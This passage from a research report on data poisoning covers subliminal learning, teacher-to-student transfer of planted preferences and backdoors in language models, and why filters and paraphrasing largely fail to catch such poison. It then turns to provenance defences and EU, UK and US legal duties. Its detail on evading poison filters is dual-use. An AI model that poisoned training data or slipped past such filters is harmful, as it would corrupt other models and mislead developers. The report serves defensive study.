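B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank, and α sets the strength of the addition. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts a million parameters, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts only 16,000. Subliminal learning was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared under ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen named wolves in 8.9 per cent of answers before training, compared with 50.4 per cent after training at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent after training at rank 512.

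The result also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. At rank 32, the rate fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent when the model was tested without the system prompt used in training. With a different system prompt in both training and testing, the rate reached 97.9 per cent at rank 8.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on behaviour. That seems right for an attacker who doesn't know how a developer will train the student model. But a developer who uses LoRA and keeps one system prompt throughout would meet the conditions for subliminal learning by accident. The conclusion also rests on models with public parameters, whereas Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

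### Poison that filters can't find

Draganov and colleagues changed the method so that teacher and student no longer need to share a starting point. They instructed a teacher model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer 52,000 ordinary requests concisely. They then discarded every answer that mentioned the target or in which another language model detected sympathy for it. The remaining answers looked harmless. For example, one in the pro-UK set converts 15 degrees Celsius to "59°".

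Google's Gemma-3 was the teacher throughout, but students from other model families still learned the preference. The researchers asked each student about 50 questions of the form "Name your favourite …" and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on data from an unbiased teacher almost never named it. The table compares the poisoned data, with a random tenth removed, with a version in which another model had paraphrased every answer.

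| Target | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, paraphrased data | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

Paraphrasing cut the Reagan effect on GPT-4.1 Mini by more than two-thirds and the Stalin effect on GPT-4.1 by three-quarters. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which understates them, but the preference did survive in most cases. The rise for the United Kingdom was eight questions in 50 and could be chance.

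Filtering did much worse. A language model given a full description of the attack flagged at most 6 per cent of the poisoned examples. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, which are designed to detect poison that forms a separate group, also failed. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison eliminated the Stalin effect but not the other three. Filtering probably did poorly because the teacher wrote every answer under the same instruction, which spread the preference thinly over the whole dataset.

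The attack's main weakness is that its effect depended on the share of the training data that was poisoned, which was 100% by default. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples in 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 in 10,000. A developer who mixed the teacher's answers with plenty of other data would therefore weaken the preference.

Questioning the finished model also helped reveal the poisoning. An automated judge flagged every set of answers from models with the simple preference, but also 30 per cent of those from an unpoisoned model. It did considerably worse when the researchers planted a backdoor that made mentions of Reagan trigger a preference for Catholicism. These experiments all concern opinions, and Draganov and colleagues did not test whether the method could pass on a technical error, such as a flaw in computer code.

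A poisoned teacher can also pass an ordinary backdoor to its student. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) considers distillation in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher corrects them. The attacker publishes a backdoored teacher and doesn't need to supply false labels or control the student's training. A very small number of the training inputs must contain the trigger, but these could come from material that the teacher's publisher supplies.

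### Buying data for cars, police forecasts and security tools

None of these experiments used driving images, crime records or malware, so their lessons for a buyer in those fields are inference.

A police department that buys a merged crime database should assume that any false records in it are intact. Merging may not dilute them within a given area. If one map square has 40 real burglaries and 30 invented ones, it still has 70 records after someone adds a million from other cities. Converting the records to weekly counts, unlike paraphrasing, preserves the effect of the false ones, because each invented burglary still adds one to the count.

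A carmaker's nearest equivalent to paraphrasing text is cropping, resizing or recompressing photographs. These changes could blur a faint pixel pattern, but a traffic cone or sticker would remain visible. Resizing could even help the attacker, as it did with Han and colleagues' altered road photographs.

Labels from another model carry a different risk. Suppose a supplier uses a backdoored sign classifier to label new photographs. The classifier labels any stop sign that happens to have the trigger on it "speed limit", and the buyer's model may learn the backdoor even though nobody altered the photographs. If no photograph contains the trigger, the backdoor can't spread this way. It is an open question whether image labels could also transmit a backdoor in the hidden way that Draganov and colleagues' text did.

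Security companies already face a version of this problem, because a malware classifier trained on antivirus verdicts inherits the antivirus products' mistakes. Paraphrasing the threat reports they buy would also give them little protection from false claims in those reports.

Partition voting protects against a limited number of poisoned examples, but a biased teacher model can poison every example it generates. A buyer of distilled data would therefore have to group the examples by teacher, but sellers who repackage other people's datasets may not know which model produced which examples.

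## Provenance records and legal duties, 2017 to 2026

In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) built a defence that compares data from different sources. They assumed that an attacker controls only some of a dataset's sources, such as a few sensors or user accounts, so the poisoned examples are grouped by source. A developer who doesn't know which supplier provided which examples can't make this comparison.

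### Testing one source at a time

The developer groups the untrusted examples by source. For each group, the developer trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except that group, then tests both on a small set of trusted examples. If the model trained without the group does better, the developer deletes the group before testing the next.

This method resembles Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), a spam-filter defence that tests one message at a time, but it tests groups of examples. A whole group affects the model more than a single example does, so the damage is easier to see. The method also needs far less training. With 1,000 examples from ten devices, it makes ten comparisons, while RONI makes at least 1,000.

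Baracaldo and colleagues simulated a network of sensors in which the compromised devices sent only poisoned data and the others sent none. In one test, two compromised devices and ten uncompromised ones supplied the data. The filter needed a lot of trusted data for a training set of about 1,000 examples. It didn't help at all with fewer than 120 trusted examples, and it removed the poison almost perfectly with 280.

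The next table shows accuracy on a two-class task when each device supplied 50 examples. A score of 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

| Devices compromised | Poison removed perfectly | No defence | Source filter | RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 92.6% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 50.6% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
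| 70% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 50.0% |

The filter helped most when the poison had made the undefended model useless. With a tenth of the devices compromised, it did slightly more harm than good, probably because it dropped any device whose removal raised accuracy at all. That can happen by chance with an uncompromised device. The results were also erratic. The filter did better with half the devices compromised than with 30 per cent, but in another test, with 100 examples per device, it gave no benefit once half were compromised.

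A follow-up, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, added a calibration step. The researchers ran 20 trials with groups of trusted examples to learn how much accuracy changes when an honest group is left out. They then dropped a device only if its effect was more than one standard deviation above the average from those trials. If the effects of honest groups follow a bell curve, the filter will still drop about one honest device in six. With 300 trusted examples, the new version improved the model even when 70 per cent of the devices were compromised.

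### Judging sources without trusted examples

A developer who bought all the data may have no trusted examples. For this case, Baracaldo and colleagues split each source's data between a training set and an evaluation set. When they judge a source, they also remove its examples from the evaluation set, because poisoned examples there would make the source look legitimate.

They showed why with a small simulation. A model trained with the poison scored 82 per cent on the full evaluation set. Removing the poison from the training data alone made the model seem worse, lowering its score to 78 per cent, because its outputs no longer matched the poisoned examples in the evaluation set. When the researchers removed those examples as well, accuracy rose to 93 per cent. Removing the poison from both sets requires a record of sources, since nothing else links the poison in one set to the poison in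 the other.

One malicious source can still protect another from detection. In the follow-up's example, device A's poison shifts the model's boundary, and device B adds mislabelled points between the true boundary and the shifted one. When the developer leaves out A, the boundary moves back and B's points count as errors. Accuracy falls from 89 to 78 per cent, so A's data appears legitimate. B is still detectable, so the researchers' remedy is to recheck the remaining sources each time they remove one. With 100 sources, this could require up to 10,000 comparisons instead of 100. Even without collusion, the version of the method that uses no trusted data stopped helping once a quarter of the data was poisoned.

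### When the source is missing or forged

Both versions assume that nobody can forge the source field. If ten honest devices and two dishonest ones each supply 100 examples, 200 of the 1,200 examples, or 16.7 per cent, are poisoned. Leaving out one dishonest device lowers the poisoned share to 100 in 1,100, or 9.1 per cent, and the model should improve.

If the attacker spreads the same 200 examples evenly under the names of the ten honest devices, each name covers 100 genuine examples and 20 poisoned ones. Removing any one name leaves 180 poisoned examples in 1,080, which is still 16.7 per cent, so no source stands out.

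Laundering has a similar effect without forgery. If a reseller merges 12 suppliers' data and deletes their names, the developer has one large group and can only keep or discard all of it. An attacker can instead buy hundreds of accounts, as Gmail's spammers could, so that each group is too small to have a measurable effect. The follow-up partly addresses this by repeatedly testing each small group alongside 10 to 20 randomly chosen others and averaging the results.

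### What hashes, signatures and logs prove

Cryptography can make a source field harder to forge. The simplest tool is a hash, which can show that a file is unchanged but not who published it. If an attacker replaces both the file and the published hash, the new file will pass the check.

A digital signature adds the publisher's identity. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file. It can't show whether that person stole the key or whether the publisher was honest.

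A custody log records who handled the data, when, and what they changed. In one common design, each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so if someone rewrites an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next. Checking the hashes can show whether entries were altered or reordered, but not whether someone changed the data without logging it.

Stokes, England and Kane (2021) combined all three in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. In their system, a dataset's creator writes a manifest, a file that describes the data and contains hashes of the examples and labels, then signs it and enters it in a public ledger. A developer checks the data against the manifest before training, and large datasets can have a separate hash for each chunk. The finished model gets its own manifest, linked to those of its data and software,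 so a carmaker that bought the model could trace it back to its datasets.

Stokes and colleagues prefer hash checks to statistical detection, which misses some poison and flags some clean data. A hash check hardly ever misses a change or flags unaltered data, but it detects only tampering that happened after the creator signed the data. Their claim that the system's integrity is "assured" once every hash matches is true of that tampering, but too strong for poison that was already in the data.

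NIST's 2025 taxonomy helps show which attacks signing can stop. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage at which they occur. The capabilities include control over training data, model parameters, source code or the inputs to a finished model. Signing makes it harder for an outsider to alter stored data, parameters or code, but it does not stop someone from submitting poisoned files under their own name, as in the backdoor attacks on malware classifiers.

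NIST treats provenance as one measure among several. For indiscriminate poisoning, it suggests cleaning the data, then using integrity checks to protect the cleaned copy. It calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against", and describes building models that resist poisoning by their own suppliers as a critical open problem. Its advice for generative models includes treating the model as an untrusted component and limiting the damage its outputs can do.

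### The joint guidance of May 2025

The most detailed official advice on provenance records is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends that organisations sign the original data, have each person who revises it sign the revision, and keep the history in an append-only database. It also advises them to check the database's certificate before every training run, and to stop the run and audit the database if the check fails.

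The agencies advise buyers of data to inspect a dataset before taking it in, sign it on arrival, and consider requiring a formal certificate from the seller. The same advice applies to models trained by others. The certificate would state that the seller's systems are free from *known* compromised data. This is a weak promise, because a seller who had never looked for poison could honestly make it, but it would give the buyer a named party to question later.

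In the guidance, the agencies recommend the hashes and waiting periods that Carlini and colleagues proposed for lists of web addresses and for Wikipedia snapshots. Neither remedy works for ordinary web crawls, so there they suggest relying on agreement between sites. For example, a developer might accept an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This makes an attack harder, but websites copy one another, just as antivirus companies copied Kaspersky's false verdicts, so 20 matching pages may have a single source. The agencies advise organisations that can't vet a web crawl not to use one for now.

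Their advice on maliciously modified data is less convincing in two places. They recommend adding clean examples to outnumber the poisoned ones when the poisoned ones are few. But later in 2025, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. They also treat a slow decline in a model's performance as a sign of natural change in the data, and an abrupt decline as a sign of attack. An attacker can exploit that rule by poisoning the data gradually, as in the Boiling Frog attack on network monitors.

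### A signed record can still be false

Suppose an officer records a serious assault as a minor one and signs the entry. The entry is wrong, but it passes every check because the hash matches, the signature is valid, and the log shows no later changes.

Baracaldo and colleagues describe an equivalent for sensors, in which a factory manager who wants lenient pollution limits releases a harmful chemical beside an air sensor on days when the air should be good. The sensor measures correctly and signs its reading, but a model trained on the readings fails to learn that the chemical worsens the air. The NSA acknowledges in its guidance that content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, likewise cannot by themselves establish whether the content is true.

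The best argument for provenance records is that a developer can audit, exclude or sue a source it can identify. If Los Angeles police had recorded which officer entered each of the 14,000 assaults they misclassified, an auditor could have checked whether a few officers or stations were responsible. Police in Mesa could have left out any records from the sheriff's office that a court had criticised. *Poison Forensics* makes a similar point about its method, which traces a particular error to the training examples behind it. Provenance logs can then show where those examples came from.

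This is a strong argument for keeping records, but it depends on somebody noticing the error, which is especially hard with crime counts. Excluding a source also removes its accurate records. If one station supplies all the data for a neighbourhood, excluding that station would leave the model with no data for forecasting crime there.

### Police systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of this record-keeping a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires their providers to manage how they collect, label and clean training data, and to address where it came from. The data must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15(5) requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Neither article requires hashes or signatures.

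These duties do not apply yet. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, and National Law Review reports that it moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement and critical infrastructure, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products under the sectoral laws listed in the Act's Annex I is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the delay covers most of the high-risk obligations.

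The Act treats forecasts about people differently from forecasts about places. Article 5 bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban exempts tools that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime using objective, verifiable facts. It is less clear how the ban would apply to a list like Chicago's, which scored people partly on their arrests. Other systems that assess a person's risk of offending, or of becoming a victim, count as high-risk.

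The ban does not cover a forecast for a map square, because the forecast is not about a particular person. Such a forecast may also fall outside the high-risk list, in which case Articles 10 and 15(5) would not apply to the kind of system that false crime reports can distort most easily. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* notes that the European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk. These guidelines could settle such cases.

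Article 15(5) is also a poor fit for some data poisoning by police. It opens with attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system, which describes a hacker better than an officer who is authorised to enter records. Article 10's requirement on errors is more relevant to that officer, but a software company can hardly find the errors if the police give it only the type, place and time of each crime.

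### Separate rules for cars and security tools

Cars appear in Annex I, but the 2028 date is misleading for them because Articles 10 and 15(5) of the AI Act do not apply to them directly. Cars remain under EU vehicle law, which already requires manufacturers to obtain type approval, an official check of each model before sale. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The 2026 amendment also changed EU laws on aviation and machinery, but its title, as reproduced in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), does not list the type-approval regulation.

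The main UN rule on vehicle cybersecurity, Regulation No. 155, requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers. The EU has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. Its list of threats mostly covers servers, communications, software updates and the data and code in the vehicle. A careful approval authority could ask how a carmaker checks its labelling contractors, but the regulation has no detailed requirements for training data like those in Article 10 of the EU AI Act.

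Security tools mostly fall outside the AI Act's high-risk duties. Those duties cover safety components of critical infrastructure such as power and water networks, but the Act's recitals exclude components meant solely for cybersecurity. A malware classifier that protects a power station is therefore not high-risk on that ground. Antivirus products and intrusion detectors come under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Their makers will have to assess cybersecurity risks and take care over components from other companies. It is uncertain whether an authority would treat a downloaded set of antivirus verdicts as such a component.

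| | Main EU rule | What it requires | Main duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police systems that assess individuals | AI Act, Articles 10 and 15(5) | Data governance, including origin, and measures against poisoning | 2 December 2027 |
| Cars | Type approval and UN Regulation No. 155 | Management of cybersecurity risks, including suppliers | Already in force |
| Malware and intrusion detectors | Cyber Resilience Act | Risk assessment and care over outside components | 11 December 2027 |

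### British and US police records

UK law comes closer to requiring a custody log for police data. The Data Protection Act 2018 requires police to keep personal data accurate and, as far as possible, to separate facts from personal assessments. Police must also log when staff collect, alter or disclose personal data in automated systems. These duties apply only to data about identifiable people, so they may no longer apply once a force reduces its records to weekly counts for each map square.

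US federal regulations require criminal history records to be complete and accurate if certain federal grants helped pay for the system that holds them. The regulations exclude original logs such as police blotters, the running lists of incidents that a place-based forecasting model would more naturally be trained on. They also don't specify how a vendor should check such data before training on it.

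### What authorities have enforced

The duties in Articles 10 and 15(5) of the EU AI Act do not apply to high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody has yet enforced them. The Act's ban on individual crime prediction has applied since February 2025, but there appears to be no public record of a fine under it. Vehicle authorities can enforce UN Regulation No. 155 by refusing approval, though no publicly known refusal seems to have been based on poisoned training data.

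US investigators have dealt with falsified and discriminatory policing through court-supervised agreements, but none of the agreements Richardson and colleagues examined restricted the use of the old records.
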